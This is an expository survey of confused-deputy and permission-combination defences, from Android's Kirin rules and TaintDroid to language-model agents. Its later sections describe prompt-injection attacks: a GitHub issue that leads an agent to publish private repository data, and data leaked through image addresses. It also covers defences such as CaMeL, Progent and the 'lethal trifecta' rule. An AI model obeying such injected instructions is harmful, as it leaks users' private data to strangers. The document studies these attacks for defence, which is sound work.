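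The method can also block useful work. A program may run an applet and then need a right that the applet lacked, such as the right to update a database. Abadi and Fournet therefore introduced an operation called Accept, which lets trusted code check the applet's result and then restore some of the lost rights. The restored rights cannot exceed the program's previous rights or the trusted code's own fixed rights. Security then depends on how good the check is, as with declassification.

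They believed that existing software would need few such exceptions, but they had not yet built the method into the Common Language Runtime. They considered the method a practical approximation to information-flow control, because it tracks which code has run but not which data depends on that code. The plug-in's rights therefore limit the program even if the program ignores the plug-in's answer.

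Abadi and Fournet also used their method to build a Chinese Wall between two contractors' code. The program starts with permission to run code from company A and from company B. A's code has only the first permission, so the program loses the second when it runs that code. Any later attempt to run B's code fails, and the administrator can forbid the program to restore the lost permission.

The system keeps R separately for each thread or process, so this wall lasts only for that run. A user can start a second process with both permissions intact and run B's code there. As Brewer and Nash warned, a wall meant to restrict the user needs a record that persists across processes.

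## Android permission combinations and Kirin, from 2009

On Windows or Linux, a program traditionally runs with all the rights of the user who starts it. Android, Google's operating system for phones, makes each app a separate subject with its own permissions. A monitor can therefore compare an app's permissions with a list of forbidden combinations before the app runs. In 2009 William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel presented such a monitor, called Kirin, in *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification*.

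### Permissions at installation

Every Android app has a manifest, a file where the developer lists the permissions the app needs. Until 2015, Android showed users this list when they installed the app, and they had to accept all of it or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues counted 134 permissions in Android 2.2 (*Android Permissions*, 2012).

Android sorts permissions by how much harm they can do. Felt, Wang and colleagues (2011) describe three levels in *Permission Re-Delegation*. Normal permissions, such as changing the wallpaper, might let an app annoy the user, and Android grants them without asking. Dangerous permissions, such as recording audio, need the user's approval. Signature permissions protect the most powerful functions, such as deleting other apps' data.

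These levels rate each permission separately. If an app requests permission to record audio and use the internet, the user sees two lines in a list and has to work out what the two allow together.

### Deriving a rule in five steps

Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel derived their rules from the harm they wanted to prevent. For an app that eavesdrops on phone calls, the derivation goes roughly as follows:

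1. Identify something worth protecting. Here it is the user's conversation, which the phone's microphone picks up.
2. Work out how apps can interact with it. Android announces incoming calls to apps with the phone-state permission. An app with the audio permission can record, and an app with internet access can send the recording away.
3. State the security goal and the threat to it. The goal is to keep calls confidential, and the threat is an app that secretly records a call and transmits it.
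4. Turn the threat into a requirement. No app may detect a call, record it and send out the recording.
5. Fit the requirement to what the phone can check. At installation, Kirin can see only which permissions an app requests, so the rule forbids any app from holding phone state, audio recording and internet access together.

The last step makes the rule stricter than the requirement. An app that uploads voice notes may read the phone state only to stop recording when a call comes in. Such an app breaks the rule even though it never records a call.

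### The nine rules

Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel published nine rules of three types. Two cover the call eavesdropper, because Android reports outgoing calls through a separate permission. Two more cover location tracking, one for precise location and one for approximate location.

| Type | An app may not have | Harm the rule is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Single permission | Debugging of other apps | Interfering with another app |
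| Several permissions | Phone state, audio recording, internet | Eavesdropping on incoming calls |
| Several permissions | Outgoing calls, audio recording, internet | Eavesdropping on outgoing calls |
| Several permissions | Precise location, internet, start with the phone | Constant tracking |
| Several permissions | Approximate location, internet, start with the phone | Constant tracking |
| Several permissions | Receiving texts, changing stored texts | Hiding or altering incoming messages |
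| Several permissions | Sending texts, changing stored texts | Sending messages and removing the evidence |
| Several permissions | Adding shortcuts, removing shortcuts | Replacing an app's icon with one that opens an impostor |
| Permission and interface | Setting preferred apps, while offering to handle calls | Taking over the user's calls |

The tracking rules apply only to apps that have location access, internet access and permission to start whenever the phone does. Such apps can track the user without being opened. Forbidding every app with both location and internet access would have excluded most map and weather apps.

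The last rule combines a permission with an action string, which is the name of an event or request that Android passes to apps. An app's manifest lists the action strings it responds to. An app that has permission to set preferred apps and responds to requests to make a call could install itself as the phone's dialler.

### The rule language

Kirin's rule language therefore lets a rule name both permissions and action strings. Let Pᵢ be the permissions that rule *i* names and Aᵢ its action strings. If an app's manifest declares permissions P and action strings A, the app breaks the rule if and only if

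Pᵢ ⊆ P and Aᵢ ⊆ A.

Kirin accepts an app only if it breaks none of the rules. This is the formal definition of a forbidden combination given earlier, where H contains the app's permissions and action strings and F is the list of rules.

The check is fast because the nine rules contain only 21 entries in total, and Kirin just looks each one up in the manifest. Each rule names the permissions directly, so the difficult questions that come with mutually exclusive roles don't arise.

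If an app breaks a rule, the installer can refuse it or display a warning that the user can override. Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel considered refusal safer, because some users will override a warning they don't understand.

### The test on 311 apps

Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel tried the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in Google's app store. Ten broke at least one rule. Five had dangerous functions that called for great caution, while the other five had a plausible need for the permissions. For instance, an app that continuously shares its user's location with friends needs what the tracking rules forbid.

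The paper's figure of 1.6 percent counts only the five suspicious apps. A user would have seen a refusal or warning for all ten flagged apps, or 3.2 percent of the sample. Either rate is low enough for the rules to be practical on a phone. But the sample consisted of popular apps rather than known malware, so the test measured how often the rules would interrupt users, not how many attacks they would stop.

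Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel acknowledged that their rule language can't express rules that depend on history, such as one that blocks an app's internet access only after the app has recorded something. Kirin also checks only what the manifest declares, so it can identify an app that could record a call and send it, but not whether the app contains code to do so.

### Apps that pool their permissions

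Kirin examines one app at a time, so it can miss a dangerous combination of permissions split between two apps. Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Soundcomber* (2011). They assumed that the phone would refuse any untrusted app with both microphone and internet access, and cited Kirin as a system that could do so. Their demonstration app therefore asked for the microphone but not the internet. It picked out a small amount of valuable information from the user's calls, such as a card number, and passed it to a second app that had internet access but not microphone access, so neither app broke the rules.

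The second app may be designed to collude with the first, or it may be a legitimate program, such as a browser that opens any address another app gives it. Blocking messages between apps doesn't solve the problem, because two colluding apps can communicate through a covert channel, such as a phone setting that one app changes and the other reads. These channels are slow, but fast enough to send something as short as a card number.

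Collusion also defeats separation of duty, but a dishonest clerk has to find a willing accomplice. A dishonest developer can write both apps and only has to persuade the user to install them.

A stricter monitor could test the combined permissions of every pair of apps. A phone with 40 apps has 780 pairs, which a computer can check easily, but almost every pair would fail. If one app may use the microphone and read the phone state, it forms the forbidden triple with every app that has internet access, and most phones have many of those.

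Schlegel and colleagues instead built a monitor that blocks all recording while the user is calling a number on a protected list, such as a bank's. This works no matter how the apps share their permissions, because no app obtains the recording. But someone has to list the sensitive numbers in advance.

*Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (2012) describes a broader defence that checks the chain of apps behind a request. The defence also controls files and local network connections that apps could use to communicate outside Android's normal messages. Its designers tested it against colluding apps and confused deputies.

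### Permission re-delegation

An app can get a protected action performed without colluding with another app if it finds a confused deputy. Felt, Wang and colleagues studied this as permission re-delegation, in which an app with a permission performs a protected action for an app without it. In one of their examples, the Settings app on Android 2.2 turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS tracking on or off when it received a message from its own buttons, but it accepted the same message from any other app, including one with no permissions.

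A study examined 872 apps: Android's 16 core system apps, 756 popular free apps and 100 popular paid ones. It found that 320 of them (37 percent) held important permissions and had a part that other apps could start in the background. This made them possible deputies, though not necessarily vulnerable ones. A closer search of the system apps found 15 flaws in five of them, and Google's Android team confirmed and fixed several.

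Hardy's remedy for a confused deputy was to have the requester supply a capability. Felt and colleagues rejected this for Android because a carelessly written deputy could still use its own capability instead of the requester's. They wanted a defence that didn't rely on app developers, who aren't harmed when their apps act as deputies.

Their solution, IPC Inspection, reduces a deputy's permissions when it receives a message. If requester R sends a message to deputy D, the system sets

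P(D) := P(D) ∩ P(R).

When an app without the GPS permission asks Settings to switch on tracking, Settings loses that permission and the attempt fails. This applies between apps the same intersection of permissions that Abadi and Fournet used inside a program. To avoid disrupting the user, Android starts a separate copy of the receiving app to handle the request, while the copy on the screen keeps its permissions.

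Felt and colleagues left out two features of Abadi and Fournet's method. Their design doesn't let a deputy restore permissions it has lost, because developers might do so whenever an error appeared. It also lets an app that asks another app a question keep its permissions when it receives the answer. A malicious answer could exploit this exception, but many ordinary apps would stop working without it. For example, Beer Cloud asks a separate barcode scanner to identify a beer and then searches for nearby bars that serve it. If receiving the answer reduced Beer Cloud's permissions to those of the scanner, Beer Cloud could no longer use the phone's location.

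Even with this exception, Beer Cloud would have to request camera access, or the scanner would lose the access it needs. A file browser that sends files through Gmail would have to request internet access. These extra permissions make a rule like Kirin's less useful. The file browser would appear to have access to both the user's files and the internet, although it uses the internet only through Gmail.

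IPC Inspection stopped all the attacks that Felt and colleagues had found. But it doesn't stop a deputy app that cooperates on purpose, because it can save a request and carry it out later with its full permissions. It also doesn't prevent an app from passing on private data it obtained legitimately.

### Combinations mined from data

Kirin's rules depend on experts imagining each attack. *Permission-Combination-based Scheme for Android Mobile Malware Detection* (Liang and Du, 2014) describes a program that finds suspicious combinations by comparing malware with harmless apps. The comparison used 1,260 malware samples from 49 families, collected in 2010 and 2011, and 741 free apps from Google's store.

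Their program counts how often apps request each combination of *k* permissions, for *k* from 1 to 6. If a fraction F_m of a malware family and a fraction F_b of harmless apps request a combination, its score is

D = F_m − F_b.

For each family with at least ten samples, the program takes the 20 most common combinations and keeps those that score at least 90 percentage points. The final list combines the rules for all the families. Scoring families separately matters because most of the malware abused text messages, so rules based on the whole collection would have missed other kinds.

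Some of the resulting rules make sense as descriptions of an attack, such as one that combines precise location with internet access and the right to change contacts. Others look accidental, such as one for the Geinimi family that combines phone state with mounting storage and changing the wallpaper. A malware author can drop the wallpaper permission without giving up anything important, but an app needs all three permissions in Kirin's rule to record calls and send them out by itself.

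Liang and Du tested the rules on 980 malware samples and 401 harmless apps that they hadn't used to create the rules. They reported that the method detected up to 96 percent of malware and recognised up to 88 percent of harmless apps, but these two results come from rules of different sizes. Rules with one permission detected 96.6 percent of malware but recognised only 49.4 percent of harmless apps. Rules with six permissions detected only 83.6 percent of malware but recognised 87.5 percent of harmless apps.

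### Why most alarms are false

In Liang and Du's test, malware outnumbered harmless apps by more than two to one. A real app store contains far less malware, which changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1 percent of apps are malware. Let *h* be the fraction of malware that the rules catch and *f* the fraction of harmless apps that they flag by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is

0.01*h* / (0.01*h* + 0.99*f*).

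In a set of 10,000 apps that includes 100 pieces of malware, a single set of rules that achieved both of the best results would catch 96 pieces of malware and flag 1,188 (12 percent) of the 9,900 harmless apps. Only 96 of the 1,284 alarms, about 7 in 100, would be correct.

The table gives the same calculation for each size of rule that Liang and Du actually tested.

| Permissions in each rule | Malware caught, out of 100 | Harmless apps flagged, out of 9,900 | Correct alarms |
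|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 5,011 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 96 | 5,533 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 94 | 4,419 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 94 | 3,826 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 91 | 3,851 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 84 | 1,235 | 6.3% |

For half the alarms to be correct, the six-permission rules could flag only about 84 of the 9,900 harmless apps, or less than 1 percent. Kirin's nine rules flagged 3.2 percent of popular apps. If all of those apps were harmless and Kirin caught every piece of malware, which nobody has shown, about 24 percent of its alarms would be correct.

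These numbers matter less if an alarm only sends an app to an expert for closer inspection, but a great deal if the phone refuses the app or warns the user, who would soon learn that the warnings are usually wrong.

Internet access makes false alarms harder to reduce because, as Liang and Du noted, malware and harmless apps both request it frequently. If nearly every app has internet access, adding it to a forbidden set barely narrows the rule. Kirin's rule against combining phone state, audio and internet access then works almost like a ban on combining the first two.

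### Following the data

A third approach is to watch what apps do with private data. *TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2010) describes a modified version of Android that attaches a label, or taint, to data from private sources such as the GPS receiver and the address book. The label spreads to anything an app computes from that data, and the system records when labelled data leaves over the network.

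Each label consists of 32 bits, one for each type of private data. If location data has the label 01 and contact data has 10, a value that combines the two gets 11. Combining labels this way is the same operation as ⊕ in Denning's lattice.

Labelling every byte of memory would have made phones far too slow, so TaintDroid keeps a label for each variable in an app's code and, in its original design, a single label for each file and each message between apps. These labels follow data from one app to another. If a location app openly passes its data to an app with internet access, TaintDroid detects when the second app sends it out, even though neither app breaks a rule on permission combinations.

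Enck and colleagues selected apps for a 2010 trial from a set of 1,100 popular free ones. Of these, 358 had internet access together with location, camera or audio permission, so a ban on such pairs would have removed almost a third of the set. The researchers chose 30 of the 358 at random and used each by hand while TaintDroid ran.

Two-thirds of the 30 apps used private data suspiciously. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising or analytics companies without the user's consent. Twenty had permission to read the phone state and use the internet, enough to send the phone's unique identification number, but TaintDroid detected only nine doing so. A ban on that pair of permissions would have blocked all twenty. The other eleven might still have sent the number if the researchers had used them differently, and a ban would apply however the apps were used.

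TaintDroid also can't tell whether the user wants a transfer. A weather app has to send a location to get the local forecast, and the trial recorded 37 clearly legitimate transfers to Google's map service. The researchers had to check each app's screens and terms to determine whether users had agreed. TaintDroid only recorded transfers and didn't block them.

Malicious apps can evade TaintDroid because it doesn't track Denning's implicit flows or covert channels like those Schlegel and colleagues used. It can also label too much data. A SIM card's identification number includes country and network codes that Android uses for many other purposes. When TaintDroid labelled the whole number, the label spread to unrelated data, so the researchers turned that label off for their trial. The abstract of the original *TaintDroid* paper reports that tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by 14 percent.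 In the 2014 version, the slowdown was 32 percent, partly because Android had become faster at the work that tracking doesn't affect.

### Whether users read the prompts

Android's own protection depended on users reading the permission list. In 2011, Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether they did, through an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study in which a researcher watched 25 others install apps on their own phones.

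In both studies, only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory study, 42 percent didn't know that permissions existed. The survey showed each person three permissions and asked what each one allowed, and only 3 percent answered all three correctly.

Most survey respondents said they had once decided against an app because of its permissions, but only 20 percent of laboratory participants could describe such an occasion in detail. The same share knew about the permissions and understood them reasonably well. Felt and colleagues suggested that this minority could protect others by writing reviews.

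The survey asked about one permission at a time. Recognising a dangerous combination is harder, because the user has to understand each permission and then think of an attack that uses them together. Rules like Kirin's don't require users to do this unless the phone lets them override a refusal.

### Prompts while the app runs

In 2015 Android 6.0 replaced the list shown at installation with run-time prompts for dangerous permissions. An app now requests camera access, for example, when it needs the camera, and the user can refuse and keep the app. Web browsers and Apple's phones already worked this way. The prompt appears while the user is doing something, so the reason for the request is often clearer than it was in the list. The studies by Felt, Ha and colleagues covered only the older system, so their 17 percent figure doesn't measure attention to these prompts.

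Run-time prompts make combinations less visible in one respect. The old list showed an app's permissions together, but now a user might allow the microphone in March and phone state in June without seeing both requests on one screen. Android 6.0 also began to grant internet access automatically, so users see no prompt for the permission that would let an app send a recording off the phone.

A run-time prompt could instead describe a combination or a chain of apps. Felt, Wang and colleagues had proposed this for re-delegation. If one app asked another to send a text message, the phone would ask the user whether to allow both apps to do it. Android's standard prompts name only the app that requests the permission.

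### From pairs of permissions to the source of the app

Android never adopted Kirin's rules, but Google later introduced a narrower check at installation. SecurityWeek's *Google Announces Enhanced Fraud Protection for Android* describes Google piloting a feature in Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner. The feature looks for four permissions that let an app receive text messages, read them, read notifications or use the accessibility functions designed for people with disabilities. Fraudsters use these permissions to intercept the one-time passwords that banks send.

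The feature applies to sideloaded apps, which users install from a browser, messaging app or file manager instead of an app store. According to OODA Loop, which reported that the pilot began in Singapore, a request for any one of the four permissions is enough for Play Protect to block such an app. Google tells developers that these apps count as high-risk because of both their source and their permissions, and Google's help page for businesses confirms that the block is automatic. By early 2026 the feature was active in 185 markets on about 2.8 billion devices, according to Bayton's *What is enhanced fraud protection, and can it block enterprise apps?*

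In the earlier notation, F contains four pairs, each combining "sideloaded" with one of the permissions. Like Kirin's ninth rule, each pair joins a permission with another fact about the app. Here that fact is where the app came from, which distinguishes apps much better than internet access does.

It can also raise the base rate of malware. If sideloaded apps are more often malicious than store apps, the same permission is stronger evidence that an app is malicious. With Liang and Du's six-permission rules, for example, about 6 in 100 alarms are correct if 1 percent of apps are malware, but about 43 in 100 are if 10 percent are malware.

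The block still affects harmless apps. Bayton warns that if a company sideloads its own app onto employees' phones, the app may be blocked if it reads text messages. The company can avoid this by distributing the app through Google's managed store or its own device-management system, which changes where the app comes from but not its permissions.

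## Language-model agents as confused deputies, from 2022

Android can identify which app sent a request, so IPC Inspection can reduce the receiving app's permissions to match the sender's. But a language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Prompt injection, named in 2022, is therefore the same kind of failure as the accident at Tymshare, but it gives the attacker more control.

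### From a file name to a whole request

The Tymshare customer controlled only the name of a file. The compiler's code determined that it would write debugging output to that file, and no file name could make it read the billing records or send them to anyone. By contrast, text in an agent's context window can influence which tool the agent calls, with what arguments and how often. An attacker can supply this text without dealing with the agent directly, by leaving it where the agent will read it.

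SQL injection, an older attack on databases, also turns data into instructions. A visitor types a database command into a web form, and a poorly written program inserts it into a command of its own. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never have such a fix, because a model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. The article calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Developers should therefore limit what a model can do when an attack succeeds, and may have to avoid using one where the remaining risk is too high.

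David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the agent has rights R and the writer has rights P, the agent continues with R ∩ P. IPC Inspection uses the same intersection for apps. With an agent, the harness has to apply the rule before the model reads the text. Private data already in the context remains at risk, because even a stranger usually has the right to post a public comment, and the agent could use that right to leak the data.

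### The GitHub issue of May 2025

GitHub stores programmers' projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can report a problem with a public repository by opening an issue. GitHub also provides a server that connects AI agents to a user's account through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools. Willison notes in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that an agent can then read issues in repositories the user has access to, and can submit pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project.

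Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how a stranger can use this access against the user. The security company's researchers set up a GitHub account with a public game repository and several private repositories, and connected it to Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus.

| Step | Authority used | On whose behalf |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A stranger opens an issue on the public game, asking for more information about its author | Stranger's right to post | Stranger |
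| 2. The user asks the agent to look at the game's open issues | User's control of the agent | User |
| 3. The agent reads the issues | User's account | User |
| 4. The agent reads the private repositories | User's account | Stranger |
| 5. The agent puts what it found into a public pull request | User's account | Stranger |
| 6. The stranger reads the pull request | Anyone's right to read | Stranger |

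The confusion begins at step 4, when the agent reads the private repositories because of the issue. The agent has the right to read them, but the stranger doesn't. This meets the formal conditions for a confused deputy, including Karp's, since the stranger chose what the agent should read. GitHub can't detect the change from the account alone, because steps 3, 4 and 5 all use the same account.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, as well as the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop normally asks users to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs points out that many choose to always allow these calls. The attack didn't need a bug in the server. *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the server could reach the private data because it worked on the user's account.

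Hardy's solution would have worked here. The user named one repository and wanted the agent to read its issues, so the request could have come with a capability to do only that. The agent would then have had no authority for steps 4 and 5.

Invariant Labs proposed a cruder rule that limits each session to one repository. In the earlier notation, F contains every pair of repositories, as in a Chinese Wall with all of them in one conflict-of-interest class. Once the agent has opened the public game, it can't open any private repository. But the rule also stops the agent from copying code between the user's own projects when the user asks it to.

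In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server would scan tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This blocks one common way to steal credentials, but the scanner is unlikely to detect other private information, such as a salary.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

In 2023 Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides an agent between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in this design, and the system they built to correct it. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles this as follows:

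1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. It attaches tags that record where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model extracts an address from the email. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the same source.
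4. Before the program sends anything, a security policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags. It allows a trusted recipient and can ask the user about an unknown one.

An injection in the email can't add a tool call, because the program is already written, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The Dual LLM pattern had this flaw, and the check in step 4 is meant to catch it.

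CaMeL's designers call the tags capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they give their holder no rights. They only restrict where a value may go, so they are more like Denning's labels. The fixed program is closer to Hardy's solution because, like the compiler's code, it determines which value goes into which operation before the attacker can supply any input.

Dongol analysed both versions formally. Without tags, the quarantined model can copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. Tags prevent this, but tags that track only data miss Denning's implicit flows. These arise when a plan chooses between two actions based on an answer taken from untrusted text.

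The main test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), however, lists reduced usefulness and changes to the agent's internal design among CaMeL's drawbacks.

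### Progent's written policy

Shi, He and colleagues designed Progent as a defence that developers could add to existing agents. It checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works.

In their example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". The tasks are to summarize the user's recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker.

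| Point in the task | Proposed change to the policy | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Allow a search for Alice's email only | Adopts it as the first policy |
| After reading Alice's email | Also allow reading mail, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | Asks for approval |
| After looking up the account | Allow Slack messages only to the user | Applies it automatically |
| After reading the injection | Perhaps allow sending email | Asks for approval |

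Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically if and only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A satisfiability solver checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't, without using a language model. Replacing one permitted recipient with another fails this test because the old policy didn't permit the new recipient. The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink unless someone approves an expansion.

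In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as before. In these runs, they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. The first policy, without later changes, reduced the success rate to 2.5 percent.

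The AgentDojo figures leave out two attacks that persuade the agent to book a different legitimate hotel. Progent can't stop these, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel. It also can't stop an attack that affects only the text of the agent's answer.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct policies and that hostile tool results may loosen those policies. The solver prevents this from happening unnoticed, but it can't determine whether an expansion of permissions is legitimate. Alice's email and the injection both contain requests for new tools, and both reach the agent as tool results, so someone still has to decide which request to trust.

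### Separate authority for each part of a call

Progent's rules control which arguments a call may have, but not where those arguments came from. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, July 2026) presents a system that also checks their origin. For instance, an agent repairing software may read an automatic log of a failed test. The agent can properly use the log to learn which file failed, but anyone who can influence the log might also insert a statement that the repair has been approved.

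Under Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), the file path can come from the log once trusted code has validated it for that one field, but the approval and the choice of tool can't come from the log. The agent may quote the log in a comment, but if another agent later reads the comment, the text counts as untrusted again.

CXI requires three kinds of authority before an action goes ahead:

- Field authority covers values that control the action, such as the tool, the recipient or the file path.
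- Effect authority covers what the content will do. For a code change, this means the exact change to a particular version of the repository.
- Invocation authority is a single-use permission for the call itself, so that text in a log can't trigger a second attempt.

All three must refer to the same record of the proposed action. Any later change to the action invalidates them.

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI on 400 code-repair tasks. The agents completed 231 safely (58 percent), and no unauthorised action got through. In 73 of the other 169 cases, the system couldn't parse the model's output. In 61 it found no authority for the effect, and in 35 it carried out an authorised change that didn't solve the task. In a separate experiment, models proposed unauthorised values in 196 of 300 adversarial cases, and the gate stopped all of them.

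On AgentDojo, 199 of 720 runs ended in safe completion. Those runs cover six defence conditions, so the figure isn't a completion rate for CXI.

CXI works only if someone classifies every field of every action. The policies for the tests covered 24 types of action with 149 fields, and an audit found 18 problems, half of them severe. They included approvals written in ordinary language and content that could change a system's behaviour but had no effect check. Santos-Grueiro corrected the problems before the final evaluation and warned that policies written by others would still need review.

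### A limit set by the data's owner

In August 2026, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues approached the problem from the service's side in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They observe that an agent often works with a person's login, which gives it access to far more than its job requires. They put a trusted boundary between the agent and the service, and keep the login behind it. The data's owner writes a policy that limits what any agent may do. The agent's developer can add a second policy, but only to narrow the first.

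The boundary can also change what passes through it. If an agent requests all customer records, the boundary can narrow the search, remove some records and hide the email addresses in the rest. The hidden values never enter the context window, so an injection can't make the model repeat them.

This limits the deputy's rights but doesn't determine whose request the deputy is following. In the GitHub case, a policy for an agent that handles public issues could have blocked access to the private repositories. An agent that has to work with both public and private repositories would also need a rule about what it may post in public.

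Millstone, Akidau and colleagues tested four models on 71 tasks with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. The whole experiment had 3,621 trials. The table compares agents that had only written instructions about protected data with agents that also had the boundary.

| Result | Instructions only | Instructions and boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model or its answer, or a forbidden change occurred | 57.6% | 0.2% |
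| Agent completed the requested task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent completed permitted work without a violation or leak | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The instructions mainly changed what agents wrote in their answers. With them, exact disclosures fell from 27.5 to 3.7 percent, but the share of trials in which protected data reached the model fell only from 55.1 to 52.1 percent.

The fall in completed tasks is partly deliberate, because the policy was supposed to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 requests. With the boundary, agents completed 71.7 percent of trials on the 54 tasks where it changed the data or the request, and 90.0 percent on the five where it changed nothing. Five tasks are too few to show how often the boundary would interfere with ordinary work. Safety improved by 57.4 percentage points across all trials, but by 41.2 when each group of related tasks has equal weight.

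Some secrets leaked without passing through the boundary. In four answers, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, it searched the hidden address field for different words and reported how many records matched. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that removing a value from one response doesn't prove that nothing in the output depends on it. The same limit follows from Schneider's result on monitors that observe only a single run.

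### Requests that leave the choice open

These designs work best when the user can name the objects and actions before the agent starts. Often the user can't, because the agent has to read something to find out which ones it needs.

CaMeL's planner has difficulty even when it knows which tool to call, because it must write code to process the tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which presents a version for several agents, found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't specify the output format. The paper adds the format to every description and describes this as a modest job that developers need to do only once. Knowing the format helps the planner extract an address from a contact record, but not choose the next tool when that choice depends on the content of Alice's email.

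*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) contrasts CaMeL's fixed plan with iterative planning, in which the planner chooses one step at a time while the system hides untrusted values from it. The paper's design for agents that operate a computer omits CaMeL's security policies. Instead, it restricts how the plan can call the quarantined model and adds redundant checks inside that model.

Vague requests cause a related problem. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides requests into three types. Users can specify both the action and its details, as in "send 50 euros to this account". They can name the action and leave the details to a document, as in "pay the attached bill". Or they can leave even the action open, as in "do what this email says".

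Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against attacks that a language model improved by trial and error, learning only whether each attempt had succeeded. Attacks worked much more often when the user had not specified which action to take. They note that people typically give agents the less precise types of request.

Their results also show that testing with fixed attacks can overstate how well a defence works. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0 percent of the adapted attacks succeeded. Of the five defences that almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on that agent, only Progent also held up against the adapted ones.

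Progent handles open-ended requests by asking for approval during the task. Shi and colleagues found that only 6 percent of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. At that rate, an agent that made 50 changes a day would ask about three times. But many AgentDojo requests have clearly defined goals, and vaguer ones would probably require more approvals. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request or a mistaken approval can produce a policy that allows too much. CaMeL's designers worry about approval fatigue, and Willison warns that people who constantly have to approve actions may start agreeing to everything.

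Other designers accept less flexible agents. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes eleven researchers who deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks and consider this a valuable trade-off between usefulness and security. Such an assistant might post a summary of the user's recent mail on request, but wouldn't accept an instruction to do whatever Alice's email says.

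## Rules against three-part combinations of agent tools, from 2025

A developer can build CaMeL or Progent into an agent, but people who connect ready-made tools to an existing assistant usually can't. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives these users a simpler rule: no agent should have all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. In October 2025 Meta published a similar rule for developers. Both rules resemble Kirin's rules for Android apps but guard against a different attacker.

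### The lethal trifecta

Willison's three capabilities generalize the email agent's rights {*m*, *p*, *s*}. Private data may be an inbox, a folder or a customer database. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could use to reach the model. In April 2025 Willison had already called this mixture a "toxic combination" that MCP tools easily create, because users connect tools from many sources to the same agent.

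External communication includes requesting a web page, displaying an image or offering the user a link, as well as sending messages, because an agent can leak data through any of these. For example, an injected instruction could make an assistant add an image hosted on the attacker's server to its answer, with the user's salary at the end of the image's address. When the chat window loads the image, it sends that address, including the salary, to the attacker's server.

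Willison doesn't trust filters that claim to catch 95 percent of injections, since an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give the attacker better than even odds. Removing one of the three capabilities works even when the model follows the injected instruction.

### The leaks on Willison's list

Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects cases in which researchers made real products leak data. The GitHub attack described earlier is one of them, and the table shows six others.

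| Product and date of Willison's post | Where the attacker put the instructions | What the agent leaked | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo, May 2025 | Source code of a public project | Changes to private code | Address of an image |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Email | Sensitive data in the model's context | Address of a link or image |
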